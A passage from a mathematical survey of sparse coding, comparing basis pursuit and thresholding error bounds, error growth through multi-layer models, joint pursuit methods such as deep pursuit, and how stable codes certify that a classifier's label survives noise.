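The condition on k makes the fraction smaller than ½. With λ = 4ε, the total is below 3ε, which is less than λ, so the penalty keeps the atom's coefficient at zero and the restricted solution also solves the full problem. For a single layer, the same argument works for any λ of at least 2ε, so 4ε is a conservative choice. The error per coefficient is then at most 1.5(ε + λ), which is 4.5ε when λ = 2ε.

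The bound on the whole code follows from the bound per coefficient. Since ẑ has no false atoms, ẑ − z has at most k non-zero entries, each no larger than 7.5ε. Its squared length is at most k(7.5ε)², and therefore

‖ẑ − z‖ ≤ 7.5√k · ε.

Romano and colleagues give this bound as 7.5ε in their one-layer corollary, omitting the √k, and the noise limit they derive from it has k where it should have √k. Their theorem for many layers includes the square root.

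The condition for basis pursuit doesn't depend on the coefficients or the noise, unlike the condition for thresholding. For μ = 0.05, it permits up to six active atoms, however uneven their coefficients are. The next table compares the guarantees for four active atoms with coefficients between 1 and 2. For thresholding, it uses the smallest λ that the theorem permits.

| Noise length ε | Thresholding: λ | Thresholding: error at most | Basis pursuit: λ | Basis pursuit: error at most |
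|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0 (exact form) | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.41 | 1.44 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.40 | 1.50 |
| 0.2 | none | no guarantee | 0.80 | 3.00 |

Basis pursuit has a large advantage when there is little noise, because its error shrinks with ε while the interference in the thresholded code remains. At ε = 0.1 the two bounds are close. At ε = 0.2, where the noise is only about 7 per cent as long as the signal, only basis pursuit has a guarantee. That guarantee is nearly worthless, because the true code has a length between 2.6 and 3.6, so the error of an all-zero estimate would be about as large as the bound allows.

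A coherence of 0.05 is also an optimistic assumption for a small dictionary. Even the barely overcomplete synthetic dictionary that Sulam and colleagues used, with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions, had a coherence of 0.054.

The condition for thresholding can be looser than the one for basis pursuit, although Papyan and colleagues expect it to be stricter. If all coefficients are equal and there is no noise, the limit for thresholding is ½(1 + 1/μ) atoms, or 10.5 for μ = 0.05, compared with 7 for basis pursuit. The thresholding theorem permits more atoms whenever the noise is weak and the smallest coefficient is more than about two thirds of the largest, but it still gives a larger error.

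For convolutional layers, Papyan and colleagues prove both results with nonzero coefficients counted per patch, as in their uniqueness result. The length ε then limits the noise in each patch, so a large photograph can contain a lot of noise in total and still meet the conditions.

### How much of the error is noise

The error ẑ − z has one part that comes from the noise, G⁻¹D_Sᵀe, and one that comes from the penalty, λG⁻¹g. For every k that meets the condition, the noise part has a length of at most 1.22ε. When λ = 4ε, the penalty part can be as long as 6√k · ε, which is 12ε with four active atoms.

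Most of the error bound therefore describes a distortion that basis pursuit introduces to keep false atoms out. A least-squares fit on the selected atoms, known in signal processing as debiasing, would remove this distortion. Papyan and colleagues observe that existing convolutional networks have no similar step.

The shrinkage may do little harm to a classifier. If the clean and noisy inputs have the same λ, active atoms and coefficient signs, the shrinkage is identical in both codes, so the codes differ only by the noise part. A classifier trained on shrunken codes does not need the true coefficients, so a bound on this difference is more useful for classification than a bound on the distance from z.

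### Wrongly active atoms carry noise

An example with the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) shows how false atoms affect how far noise moves the code. For the input (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 0.5, the ReLU layer gives (0.1, 0.3, 0.5), where the first two atoms are false, and basis pursuit gives (0, 0, 0.5). Adding the noise (0, 0.1) changes the responses from (0.6, 0.8, 1) to (0.6, 0.9, 1.08). The ReLU code becomes (0.1, 0.4, 0.58), a move of (0, 0.1, 0.08) with length 0.128. The basis pursuit code becomes (0, 0, 0.58), a move of length 0.08.

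The noise affects both algorithms equally through the third atom, but it also affects the ReLU layer through the second atom, which should be inactive. Each active atom passes on the component of the noise along its own direction, while an inactive atom passes on nothing as long as its response stays below the threshold.

The difference depends on the direction of the noise. The next table shows three noise vectors, each of length 0.1:

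| Noise | ReLU code moves by | Basis pursuit code moves by |
|---|---|---|
| (0.06, 0.08), along the third atom | 0.141 | 0.100 |
| (0, 0.1) | 0.128 | 0.080 |
| (−0.08, 0.06), perpendicular to the third atom | 0.100 | 0 |

Noise at right angles to the only active atom has no effect on the basis pursuit code. Noise in any direction affects the ReLU layer here, because its three active atoms span the plane. Noise along the third atom is the worst case for both. This noise also raises the responses of the two similar atoms, so part of it appears more than once in the ReLU layer's output.

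A ReLU layer could avoid the false atoms with a higher threshold. At λ = 0.9, the layer and basis pursuit both give (0, 0, 0.1) for the clean input and (0, 0, 0.18) for the input with noise (0, 0.1). The noise again moves the code by 0.08, but this threshold removes nine tenths of the true coefficient. The layer's code contains only the third atom when λ is between 0.8 and 1, so the layer can keep at most 0.2 of the coefficient. Basis pursuit finds that single atom for every λ between 0 and 1, so it can keep almost the whole coefficient.

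The basis pursuit theorem doesn't cover the example. The dictionary's coherence μ is 0.8, so the theorem's limit on the number of active atoms, ⅓(1 + 1/μ), is 0.75, which is less than one. Basis pursuit still succeeds, because coherence conditions are often stricter than necessary. The theorem therefore can't explain why basis pursuit succeeds for dictionaries like this one.

### A bound that needs no true code

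Sulam and colleagues approach the same question without assuming that a sparse code generated the input. Let ẑ be the basis pursuit code of x, and ẑ′ that of x + e, for the same λ. Each code minimises a convex objective, so a small step from either code towards the other cannot improve its own objective. Adding these two conditions cancels the penalty terms and leaves

‖D(ẑ′ − ẑ)‖² ≤ (D(ẑ′ − ẑ))ᵀe.

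The right-hand side is at most ‖D(ẑ′ − ẑ)‖ · ε, and dividing by ‖D(ẑ′ − ẑ)‖ gives

‖D(ẑ′ − ẑ)‖ ≤ ε.

The basis pursuit reconstruction Dẑ never changes by more than the length of the noise. This holds for every input, every λ and every dictionary, however coherent. With a ReLU layer, the reconstruction can change by more than that. In the three-atom example, noise of length 0.1 along the third atom changes the ReLU code by (0.06, 0.08, 0.1). Multiplying this change by D gives (0.12, 0.16), so the reconstruction changes by 0.2, twice the length of the noise.

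The code can change substantially even when the reconstruction barely changes. If two atoms were identical, the coefficient could move from one to the other without changing the reconstruction at all. Bounding the change in the code also requires that the active atoms be distinct enough and that the noise not activate too many new ones.

The encoder gap measures the danger of new atoms. For each atom, compute how far its inner product with the unexplained remainder is from the limit λ. This slack is zero for active atoms. Set aside the s atoms with the least slack, and the encoder gap is the smallest slack among the rest. Noise of length ε can change the inner product by at most 2ε: ε from the noise and another ε from the movement of the reconstruction. If the gap is larger than 2ε, the remaining atoms stay inactive, so ẑ′ and ẑ differ in at most s places. The RIP constant for s entries then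 gives

‖ẑ′ − ẑ‖ ≤ ε/√(1 − δₛ).

In the three-atom example, the unexplained remainder is (0.3, 0.4), and the slacks are 0.2, 0.1 and 0. With s = 1, the gap is 0.1 and δ₁ = 0, so noise shorter than 0.05 moves the code by no more than the length of the noise. With s = 2, the gap is 0.2 and the bound holds for noise of length up to 0.1, but the factor rises to 1/√0.2 ≈ 2.24 because the set can include two atoms with an inner product of 0.8.

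This bound has a much smaller constant than the theorem based on a true code, and anyone can check the encoder gap on a photograph. Sulam and colleagues use the bound to certify that a perturbation cannot change a classifier's answer. The RIP constant still has to come from the coherence or a similar measure.

### On the same atoms, thresholding can be steadier

So far basis pursuit has had the advantage because it chose fewer atoms. Now suppose both algorithms use the same support S, and the noise e changes neither the support nor the signs. The thresholded code then moves by D_Sᵀe, the inner products of the noise with the active atoms. The basis pursuit code moves by G⁻¹D_Sᵀe, the coefficients of the least-squares fit to the noise, because G⁻¹D_Sᵀ is the pseudo-inverse of D_S.

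When the atoms are at right angles, G is the identity matrix and the two movements are equal. When they are similar, the least-squares fit can need very large coefficients. Take two active atoms with an inner product of 0.8 and noise of length ε along their sum or their difference:

| Direction of the noise | Thresholded code moves by | Basis pursuit code moves by |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the atoms | 1.34ε | 0.75ε |
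| Difference of the atoms | 0.45ε | 2.24ε |

Noise along the sum of the two atoms raises both responses. Thresholding counts this noise nearly twice because the atoms overlap, and basis pursuit corrects for the overlap. The same correction amplifies noise along their difference. The atoms are so alike that their difference has length only 0.63, so reproducing a unit of noise in that direction requires raising one coefficient by 1.58 and lowering the other by the same amount. In the worst case, thresholding amplifies noise by a factor of 1.34 and basis pursuit by a factor of 2.24.

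This can happen in the three-atom dictionary too. Let the true code be (0, 1, 1), so the input is (0.6, 1.8), the sum of the two similar atoms. With λ = 0.5, basis pursuit gives (0, 0.72, 0.72), which has the right support, while the ReLU layer gives (0.1, 1.3, 1.3), which has one false atom. Noise of length 0.1 along the difference of the two true atoms changes the basis pursuit code to (0, 0.88, 0.56), moving it by 0.22. The same noise moves the ReLU code by 0.10, less than half as much, even though the ReLU code has an extra atom that can carry noise.

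An attacker who can choose the noise would choose this direction against basis pursuit. The mutual inhibition that removes false atoms from the code also amplifies the difference between true ones. Recovering the coefficients requires this sensitivity, because only a small component distinguishes two similar atoms. Thresholding does not correct for the similarity between atoms, so it returns 1.3 for both coefficients when their true value is 1.

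Incoherence keeps the noise amplification small. On a fixed support, the worst-case factor is at most √(1 + (k − 1)μ) for thresholding and 1/√(1 − (k − 1)μ) for basis pursuit. Within the range of the basis pursuit theorem, (k − 1)μ is less than ⅓, which limits these factors to about 1.15 and 1.22. Even in this range, basis pursuit has no advantage over thresholding in the worst case, but its disadvantage is small. Its benefit comes entirely from selecting fewer and better atoms. For a coherent dictionary, the greater amplification on the selected atoms may outweigh that benefit, depending on the input.

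### Why a sparse code removes random noise

The bounds so far hold for the worst noise of a given norm. Random sensor noise is much less harmful because most of it lies in directions that a sparse code cannot represent.

Suppose the entries of e are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise energy, meaning its squared length, is then about dσ². Gaussian noise has the same spread along any set of perpendicular axes, so we can choose axes whose first k span the active atoms. About kσ² of the energy then lies along those k axes, and the other (d − k)σ² lies along axes perpendicular to every active atom. The reconstruction Dẑ is a combination of the active atoms, so it can contain only the noise along the first k axes, which is a fraction k/d of the noise energy.

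For a patch of 256 pixels and five active atoms, that fraction is 2 per cent. The noise has a length of about 16σ in the input but only about 2.2σ in the reconstruction. An adversary who knows the dictionary can put the whole perturbation into the span of the active atoms, so that the projection removes none of it.

False atoms make a thresholded code more sensitive to noise. Each active atom's response has noise of variance σ², so m active atoms add mσ² to the expected squared movement of the code, as long as the support stays the same. For basis pursuit, the expected squared movement is σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of G⁻¹. This sum is k for k perpendicular atoms and larger if they are not perpendicular. For two atoms with an inner product of 0.8, the result is 5.6σ², so a thresholded code with five active atoms would still be slightly steadier. When the atoms are nearly perpendicular,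 basis pursuit is steadier if it avoids even one or two false atoms.

This calculation assumes the support is known, but the algorithm has to find it from the noisy input. Noise can resemble any of the 512 atoms, and the largest response it produces is typically near 3.5σ. Chen and colleagues recommended a penalty weight of this size, which shrinks each true coefficient by about the same amount. For nearly perpendicular atoms, the squared error is then about (1 + 2 log p)kσ², where the 1 comes from the noise that gets through and the 2 log p from the shrinkage. With five active atoms, the error is about 67σ², roughly a quarter of the 256σ² in the input. With 19 active atoms, it is about the same as in the unprocessed input.

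The logarithmic factor appears because the support, the set of non-zero coefficients, is unknown. In *The Dantzig selector*, Candès and Tao (2007) proved a result of this form for a close relative of basis pursuit. Even when the unknown coefficients far outnumber the measurements, their estimator's error is within a logarithmic factor of what would be achievable if an oracle revealed which coefficients are non-zero and which of those rise above the noise.

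Applying the worst-case theorem directly to sensor grain would give a much poorer result. The noise in the patch has a length of about 16σ, so λ = 4ε would be 64σ, about 18 times the recommended weight, and only coefficients above 120σ would be sure to survive. Papyan and colleagues assume worst-case noise throughout and leave random noise to future work, but the proof for a single layer is easy to adapt. It uses ε only to limit the inner products between the noise and the atoms, which rarely exceed 3.5σ when the noise is random. Replacing ε with 3.5σ lowers λ from 64σ to 14σ and the error per coefficient from 120σ to about 26σ.

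## How errors grow through many layers, and inferring all layers together

The single-layer bounds assume that the input is a sparse combination of atoms plus a little noise. In a network, the second layer receives the first layer's estimate, including its errors. Applying a single-layer theorem to each layer in turn gives a bound for the whole network, but that bound grows very quickly with depth. Several methods avoid this growth by estimating all the layers' codes together, but their guarantees require other conditions, some of them severe.

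### Counting non-zeros patch by patch

The limit on active atoms has to apply to each patch, because a whole photograph would far exceed it. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels that uses one atom of 16 by 16 pixels for every 256 pixels has about 3,900 active atoms, while the basis pursuit theorem permits six when μ = 0.05.

However, two atoms that share no pixels have an inner product of zero, so only the atoms that overlap atom j can disturb its response. In the example, an atom can overlap a given 16 by 16 patch from 31 × 31 = 961 positions. About four of those positions hold an active atom, which is within the limit.

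Papyan and colleagues count the active atoms that touch one patch. Because each code is also the input to the layer above, they also count the non-zeros within reach of a single atom of that layer. This second count determines how much error the atom can pick up. As before, ε limits the noise in each patch, and the error bounds are local. In a fully connected layer, one patch covers the whole input, so the local counts become ordinary counts of non-zeros. The calculations below use the same number k for both counts.

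### One layer's error is the next layer's noise

The true codes satisfy z₁ = D₂z₂. If the first layer returns ẑ₁ = z₁ + e₁, the second layer receives D₂z₂ + e₁. This is again a sparse combination of atoms plus noise, so the single-layer theorem applies, with the length of e₁ in place of ε. Papyan and colleagues repeat this step up to the last layer. Let εᵢ be the bound on the error in layer i's code, with ε₀ = ε.

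For layered basis pursuit, suppose that every layer satisfies kᵢ < ⅓(1 + 1/μᵢ) and uses the penalty weight λᵢ = 4εᵢ₋₁. Then no layer's code contains a false atom, and

εᵢ = 7.5√kᵢ · εᵢ₋₁.

For layered thresholding, let bᵢ be the largest absolute value of the coefficients in layer i. If every layer meets the single-layer condition, with εᵢ₋₁ in place of ε, and the thresholds are suitable, every layer finds the right support, and

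εᵢ = √kᵢ · (εᵢ₋₁ + (kᵢ − 1)μᵢbᵢ + λᵢ).

With four non-zeros per patch, the basis pursuit bound grows by a factor of 7.5 × √4 = 15 per layer. The next table compares the two algorithms for coefficients between 1 and 2, the same coherence μ in every layer, and the smallest thresholds the theorem permits.

| Layer | Basis pursuit: λ | Basis pursuit: error at most | Thresholding: error at most | Thresholding: μ must be below (no noise) |
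|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4ε | 15ε | 4ε + 28μ | 0.071 |
| 2 | 60ε | 225ε | 16ε + 140μ | 0.014 |
| 3 | 900ε | 3,375ε | 64ε + 588μ | 0.0034 |

The noise term grows more slowly for thresholding, by a factor of 4 per layer. But thresholding also passes on the interference between atoms, which acts as noise in the next layer. With μ = 0.05, the thresholding theorem no longer applies at the second layer, even if the input is noiseless. For it to apply at the third layer, the coherence must be below 0.0034, which a dictionary with twice as many atoms as dimensions can achieve only if it has at least about 43,000 dimensions. Basis pursuit needs only μ < 0.091, at any depth.

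### What a factor of 3,375 means

The bound establishes that the error at any fixed depth shrinks in proportion to the noise, and that sufficiently weak noise never brings a false atom into any layer. But it is useless as an estimate of the error. A coefficient in the third code is guaranteed to survive only if it exceeds about 1,690ε. If the coefficients there are around 1 and the patches have a length of around 2, this guarantee requires the noise to be shorter than 0.03 per cent of the patch's length.

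A growing upper bound also doesn't show that deeper networks are less robust. Much of the 3,375 comes from shrinkage. Each layer's penalty has to exceed the largest possible error from the previous layer, so it shrinks the coefficients further, and this shrinkage counts as noise in the next layer. If the clean and noisy codes have the same supports and signs in every layer, the difference between them grows by a factor of at most 1.22 per layer, or 1.8 over three layers.

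Papyan and colleagues ask whether errors in real networks grow as the bound suggests. They suspect that the growth comes from assuming adversarial noise, and they hope that an analysis of random noise would show better-controlled errors. The theorems bound the absolute error, but they note that the relative error matters more in practice.

The experiments used synthetic signals that obey the model exactly. With three layers and no noise, layered thresholding found every support, but its relative error grew from the first layer to the last. Layered basis pursuit recovered all the codes exactly. In a two-layer test with Gaussian noise, the signal's norm was about 2,700 times the noise's. Basis pursuit with the theoretical λ did about as well as soft thresholding and worse than hard thresholding. With a hand-picked λ, it clearly beat both in the second layer, so the theoretical value was too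 large for this kind of noise.

Papyan and colleagues ran a five-layer test with very uneven coefficients. They kept the norm of the noise below a millionth of the signal's because they expected the signal to deteriorate from layer to layer. Thresholding failed to find the supports, as the theory predicts, but basis pursuit found all of them.

The dictionaries in these tests were unusually easy. Each had a single filter that moved in steps of six positions, so it had six times as many dimensions as atoms and was not overcomplete. Their coherence was at most 0.0043. The codes were also hardly sparse locally. At most nine coefficients of the first code could affect a given patch, and as many as eight of them were active. The tests confirm the theorems but provide little evidence about layers with more filters than input dimensions.

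Aberdam, Sulam and Elad (2018), in *Multi-Layer Sparse Coding*, carried out part of the missing analysis of random noise. They assumed that the noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ on each entry, and that an oracle reveals the supports. The algorithm then fits the active coefficients by least squares, layer by layer. If the active atoms are nearly perpendicular, the expected squared error in the first code is about k₁σ². If the atoms of D₂ are also dense and random, the squared error in the second code is about

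k₂σ² · (k₁/p₁),

where p₁ is the length of the first code. The noise that remains after the first layer occupies only k₁ of the p₁ entries, so an atom spread evenly over all of them picks up only that share of it. Under these assumptions the error can shrink with depth. The oracle does a lot of the work, though: Aberdam and colleagues note that the existing bounds still loosen with depth when the algorithm has to find the supports itself.

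### Starting from the deepest code

Layered methods accumulate errors because each layer after the first reconstructs the previous layer's estimate, which already contains errors. In *Multi-Layer Convolutional Sparse Modeling*, Sulam, Papyan, Romano and Elad instead compare every estimate with the original noisy input. They look for the signal closest to that input among all signals that obey the model exactly, an operation they call projection.

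The true signal is within ε of the noisy input. The projection is the closest signal in the model, so it can't be further away, and the two signals are at most 2ε apart. Both have a sparse code over the product dictionary D₁D₂⋯Dᵢ. The argument for a single layer then gives, for every layer i,

‖ẑᵢ − zᵢ‖ ≤ 2ε/√(1 − (2kᵢ − 1)μ₍ᵢ₎),

where μ₍ᵢ₎ is the coherence of the product. No error from another layer appears in this bound.

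Computing the exact projection is hard in general. The practical method runs basis pursuit once, with the product of all the dictionaries, to find the deepest code. It then multiplies that code by D_L, D_L₋₁ and so on to obtain the shallower ones, where L is the number of layers. The bound for this method is tightest at the deepest layer, and when filter sizes are similar it grows by about √3 per layer towards the input. With four non-zeros per patch in the deepest code and three layers, the bounds compare as follows:

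| Layer | Layered basis pursuit: error at most | Projection by basis pursuit: error at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15ε | 45ε |
| 2 | 225ε | 26ε |
| 3 | 3,375ε | 15ε |

A classifier normally uses the last code, where projection has by far the better bound. But projection needs the product dictionary to be incoherent, which incoherent factors don't guarantee. Let D₁ have the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and let D₂ have the atoms (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The two atoms of D₂ are perpendicular, but multiplying either one by D₁ gives the same image, (0.6, 0.8). The product therefore has a coherence of 1, and no algorithm can tell from the image which of the two atoms produced it. Sulam and his co-authors, however, report learned dictionaries whose product became less coherent with depth.

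There may also be no signals to project onto, because z₁ usually has no zeros when the atoms in D₂ are dense. Sulam and his co-authors therefore train every dictionary after the first with a penalty on non-zero entries.

### Using the zeros of the intermediate codes

Aberdam and colleagues found that dense dictionaries can work if the coefficients of the deepest code cancel to produce the zeros needed in the shallower codes. Each zero in z₁ is an equation that z₂ must satisfy. For example, suppose z₂ has two active coefficients, u and v, and one entry of z₁ equals 0.5u − 0.5v. If that entry is zero, then u = v, and only one number has to be estimated. Noise that would have made the estimates of u and v differ no longer affects the answer.

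In general, let r be the number of independent equations that come from the zeros. The k active coefficients of the deepest code have k − r degrees of freedom, so signals exist when k is larger than r. With known supports and random noise, the expected squared error of the best estimate is proportional to k − r. Projection does not use the zeros, so its error is proportional to k.

In their work on multi-layer basis pursuit, Sulam and colleagues used dense Gaussian dictionaries to generate signals with 42 of 70 coefficients active in the first code and 30 of 60 in the second. The first code's 28 zeros constrain the second code's 30 active coefficients, leaving 30 − 28 = 2 degrees of freedom, so a method that knew the supports could reduce the error bound by a factor of 30/2 = 15. These codes are far less sparse than coherence theorems require. Aberdam and colleagues regard that as realistic,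 because the intermediate outputs of trained networks are sparse but not extremely so.

Without an oracle, the algorithm has to find the zeros itself. The holistic pursuit of Aberdam and colleagues first estimates the deepest code with basis pursuit. It computes the intermediate codes from this estimate, picks an entry close to zero, and requires that entry to be exactly zero. Keeping this constraint, it solves basis pursuit again and repeats the process until it has found all the zeros. The algorithm adds one zero at a time because a wrong choice forces the code into the wrong subspace. In its basic form, it needs to know how many zeros each layer has.

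The proven gain for basis pursuit is much smaller than the oracle's. For random noise, the bound on its squared error is proportional to k without constraints. With ℓ correct zeros, it is proportional to the larger of k − ℓ and ℓ, which is never below k/2. For k = 30 and ℓ = 28, this factor falls only from 30 to 28, while the oracle's falls to 2. Aberdam and colleagues conjecture that k − ℓ is the right factor but do not prove it.

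### Penalising every code at once

Multi-layer basis pursuit, the proposal of Sulam and colleagues, replaces the search for zeros with a penalty. For two layers it minimises

½‖x − D₁D₂z₂‖² + λ₁‖D₂z₂‖₁ + λ₂‖z₂‖₁.

The only unknown is the deepest code z₂, since the first code is defined as D₂z₂. With λ₁ = 0, the problem is ordinary basis pursuit over the product dictionary. A positive λ₁ favours codes whose intermediate layer is also sparse.

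Ordinary ISTA doesn't suit this problem, because the penalty on D₂z₂ mixes the coefficients of z₂ and a separate threshold for each coefficient can't handle it. Multi-layer ISTA makes an approximation. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Compute the first code that the current deepest code implies, D₂z₂.
2. Correct it by one soft-thresholding step towards a better reconstruction of the input x.
3. Correct z₂ by one soft-thresholding step towards a better reconstruction of the new first code.

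After the first iteration, which is the ordinary forward pass, each iteration starts from codes that satisfy the chain of equations exactly.

Because of the approximation, multi-layer ISTA doesn't settle at the exact minimum. Sulam and colleagues prove that the objective ends up close to its minimum when the first layer's step size is small, but smaller steps require more iterations, and the theorem gives no rate of convergence. The theorem also covers only the value of the objective, so it doesn't bound the distance from the true codes or the effect of noise on them.

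The evidence on noise comes from a synthetic test with Gaussian noise and the dense dictionaries described above. The extra penalty reduced the error in both codes when λ₁ was set to its best value for each λ₂. Too large a λ₁ shrinks the codes and increases the error. The search for the best λ₁ used the true codes, and how to choose it without them remained an open question.

### Deep pursuit

Deep pursuit, the method of Cazenavette and colleagues, treats every layer's code as an unknown and allows small disagreements between layers. It minimises the sum of all the layers' basis pursuit objectives,

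½‖x − D₁z₁‖² + ½‖z₁ − D₂z₂‖² + … + λ₁‖z₁‖₁ + λ₂‖z₂‖₁ + …,

over non-negative codes. Layered basis pursuit minimises almost the same terms, but one layer at a time: it fixes z₁ before it looks at z₂. In deep pursuit, the second layer can cause the first to change its answer.

The effect is visible in the gradient of the misfit with respect to a code zⱼ, which has two terms:

Dⱼᵀ(Dⱼzⱼ − zⱼ₋₁) + (zⱼ − Dⱼ₊₁zⱼ₊₁).

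The first term, which also appears in layered basis pursuit, pulls zⱼ towards values that better reconstruct the layer below. The second pulls zⱼ towards what the layer above can reconstruct. The last layer has no layer above it, so its gradient has only the first term.

Suppose the first layer has two perpendicular atoms, the second has the single atom (0.6, 0.8), and all the coefficients are active. Noise of length 0.1 in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), which the second-layer atom can't represent, moves the first code by 0.1 in layered basis pursuit. In deep pursuit, the second layer limits this change to 0.05. Noise along (0.6, 0.8) looks like a real second-layer pattern, so it passes through both methods in full. The second code is the same in both methods here, so feedback improves the final code only in more complex cases, such as when it keeps a false atom out of the first layer.

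The algorithm starts from the forward pass. In each iteration it updates the layers in order, and each update is a gradient step followed by a ReLU with threshold. It also extrapolates from the previous two iterations to speed up convergence. Layer j uses the new code of the layer below but the previous iteration's code of the layer above, so feedback travels back only one layer per iteration.

Skip connections are easy to include. If a skip connection adds z₁ to the third layer's input, that layer must reconstruct z₁ + z₂, and its reconstruction error adds a term to the gradient for z₁. Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that this direct feedback from the third layer to the first is why their residual networks needed fewer iterations to become more robust to adversarial perturbations.

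They also argue that errors no longer accumulate, because all the codes are part of one basis pursuit problem. For two layers, stack the codes into one vector (z₁, z₂) and pad the input with zeros to (x, 0). The dictionary is then

| | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| reconstructs x | D₁ | 0 |
| reconstructs 0 | −I | D₂ |

where I is the identity matrix. The second row states that D₂z₂ − z₁ should be zero. Noise affects only the x part of the padded input, so a single-layer theorem for this large dictionary would bound the errors in all the codes at once. Its conditions would depend on the coherence of the large dictionary.

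### Depth, skip connections and the deep frame potential

Murdock and Lucey (2020), in *Dataless Model Selection with the Deep Frame Potential*, use the large dictionary to compare networks before training, by asking how low that coherence can be for a given architecture. Coherence depends on a single pair of atoms and is awkward to minimise, so they use the deep frame potential, which averages the size of the inner products over the pairs that the architecture allows to overlap. An average can't exceed the maximum, so the deep frame potential gives a lower bound on the coherence. The potential's minimum over all possible weights depends only on the network's depth, width and connections.

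Depth lowers this minimum because each layer adds dimensions as well as atoms. A first-layer atom dᵢ becomes a column with dᵢ in the upper block and a single −1 in the lower block. Two such columns have the same inner product as before, because their −1 entries are in different rows. But each column's squared length is now 2, so normalising the columns halves their overlap.

Suppose a network has 400 units and a 100-dimensional input. If all the units are in a single layer, the coherence can't be lower than 0.087. If they are split into two layers of 200, suitable weights bring the coherence of the large dictionary down to 0.05, though the network then has 60,000 weights instead of 40,000.

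Skip connections add non-zero blocks to the lower part of the dictionary. These blocks spread each atom over more entries, so the individual entries are smaller after normalisation, and they give the weights more freedom to cancel inner products. Densely connected networks, where every layer receives the outputs of all earlier ones, gain the most freedom. Residual networks gain some without extra parameters.

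Murdock and Lucey derive a formula for the minimum of the potential in fully connected chains. For other architectures they minimise it numerically, and according to *Reframing Neural Networks* (2021), gradient descent works well because the problem has no suboptimal local minima. The minimum correlated with validation error across various residual and densely connected networks, which is evidence about accuracy on new images but not about robustness to noise. The minimum is also only a lower bound on the potential, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the weights towards it.

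### What the theorems cover

Szeghy, Aslan and colleagues (2022), in *Structural Extensions of Basis Pursuit*, note that the stability of deep pursuit had not been proved, and offer a proof through a more general theorem. They divide the coefficients into groups, each of which can have its own penalty weight and type. The penalty can be the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, the length of the group's coefficient vector, or a mixture of the two. Penalizing the length tends to switch a whole group on or off together.

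For ordinary basis pursuit with equal weights, the theorem slightly improves on the earlier constants. Under the same condition, k < ⅓(1 + 1/μ), it permits λ = 3ε instead of 4ε and bounds the error per coefficient by 6ε instead of 7.5ε. The stricter condition k ≤ ¼(1 + 1/μ) permits a smaller λ of 2ε and lowers the error bound to 4ε. With four non-zeros per patch, a constant of 6 would reduce the growth factor in layered basis pursuit from 15 to 12 per layer, or from 3,375 to 1,728 after three layers. Szeghy and colleagues acknowledge that errors still accumulate in the layered version of their result.

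Unequal weights weaken the guarantee. If the largest weight is ten times the smallest, the same choice of constants permits only about 0.06(1 + 1/μ) active atoms, which is one atom for μ = 0.05, and the error bound rises from 6ε to 33ε. Penalties on the length of a group also weaken the guarantee, because a group with a single active coefficient counts as entirely active. One group of eight would exceed the limit for μ = 0.05.

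Deep pursuit needs separate penalty weights because the atoms of its large dictionary have different lengths. In the two-layer case, for instance, first-layer atoms have length √2 and last-layer atoms have length 1. With penalty weights that account for these lengths, the theorem gives an error bound for the joint solution that does not accumulate over layers.

The coherence condition is the weak point. In the 400-unit example, a coherence of 0.05 permits at most six non-zeros across both codes. But in the weights that achieve this coherence, each second-layer atom has 200 non-zero entries, so a single active coefficient in z₂ produces 200 non-zeros in z₁. Sparser atoms would keep z₁ sparse, but their entries are larger, and this raises the coherence because each entry is an overlap between a second-layer atom and a first-layer atom.

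This conflict is unavoidable in a plain two-layer chain with unit-length atoms and equally weighted misfits. Let m be the largest absolute entry of D₂, so that the large dictionary has a coherence μ of at least m/√2. Let z₁ and z₂ have k₁ and k₂ non-zeros, and let b be the largest absolute coefficient in z₂. Since z₁ = D₂z₂, no entry of z₁ exceeds k₂mb. The inner product of z₁ with the atom that has coefficient b is therefore at most k₁k₂m²b. It is also at least b(1 − (k₂ − 1)μ), because the other active atoms can cancel only part of b. Together these give

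2k₁k₂μ² ≥ 1 − (k₂ − 1)μ,

which is false whenever k₁ + k₂ < ½(1 + 1/μ). The coherence theorems all require at least that much sparsity, so none of them covers any non-zero signal that obeys the two-layer model exactly. The same argument rules out the version with local counts.

Weighting the second misfit by a small factor c² reduces the overlap between the layers, so the condition can hold. But the bound on the error in z₂ grows by a factor of 1/c, so the weighting only partly avoids the accumulation of error.

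Basis pursuit often succeeds even when its coherence conditions are far from met, so deep pursuit may still limit errors, as Cazenavette and colleagues argue. But their networks stop after a fixed number of iterations and use a step size trained to improve classification, so they don't compute the exact solution that the theorem describes. In their measurements, the reconstruction error rose again over the last few iterations, so the classifier received codes with a higher reconstruction error than those from a few iterations earlier.

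## When a stable code guarantees an unchanged label

A classifier's label depends only on which class has the highest score, so the code can change without changing the label. If we can bound how far noise moves the code, we can therefore find a noise level below which the label won't change. The earliest guarantees of this kind assume that a true sparse code generated every input, while later ones need only quantities we can compute from the input and the model.

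### From the code to the score

Take two classes and a linear classifier with weight vector w and offset ω. The score of a code z is wᵀz + ω, and its sign gives the label. If noise moves the code from z to z′, the score changes by wᵀ(z′ − z). An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so the change is at most ‖w‖ · ‖z′ − z‖. If the code moves by at most Δ, the label therefore stays the same as long as

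m > ‖w‖Δ,

where the margin m is the absolute value of the original score.

With several classes, each class has its own weight vector. The lead of the correct class u over another class v changes by at most ‖w_u − w_v‖Δ. Let c be the largest distance between any two class weight vectors, and let m be the correct class's lead over the next-highest-scoring class. The label does not change if m > cΔ.

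In the two-class case, m/‖w‖ is the distance from the code to the decision boundary, so the label can't change if the code moves less than this distance. Doubling the weights and the offset doubles both m and ‖w‖ and leaves the distance unchanged, so a large margin is meaningful only relative to the size of the weights.

### Guarantees for exactly sparse data

Romano and colleagues combined this argument with the bounds on the error in the code. They assume that every input is x = Dz for a sparse z and that the sign of wᵀz + ω is the true label. Suppose an algorithm returns a code with at most k non-zero entries that fits the noisy input to within ε. This code lies within 2ε/√(1 − δ) of the true one, where δ is the RIP constant for 2k entries. The predicted label is therefore right if

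ε < m√(1 − δ)/(2‖w‖).

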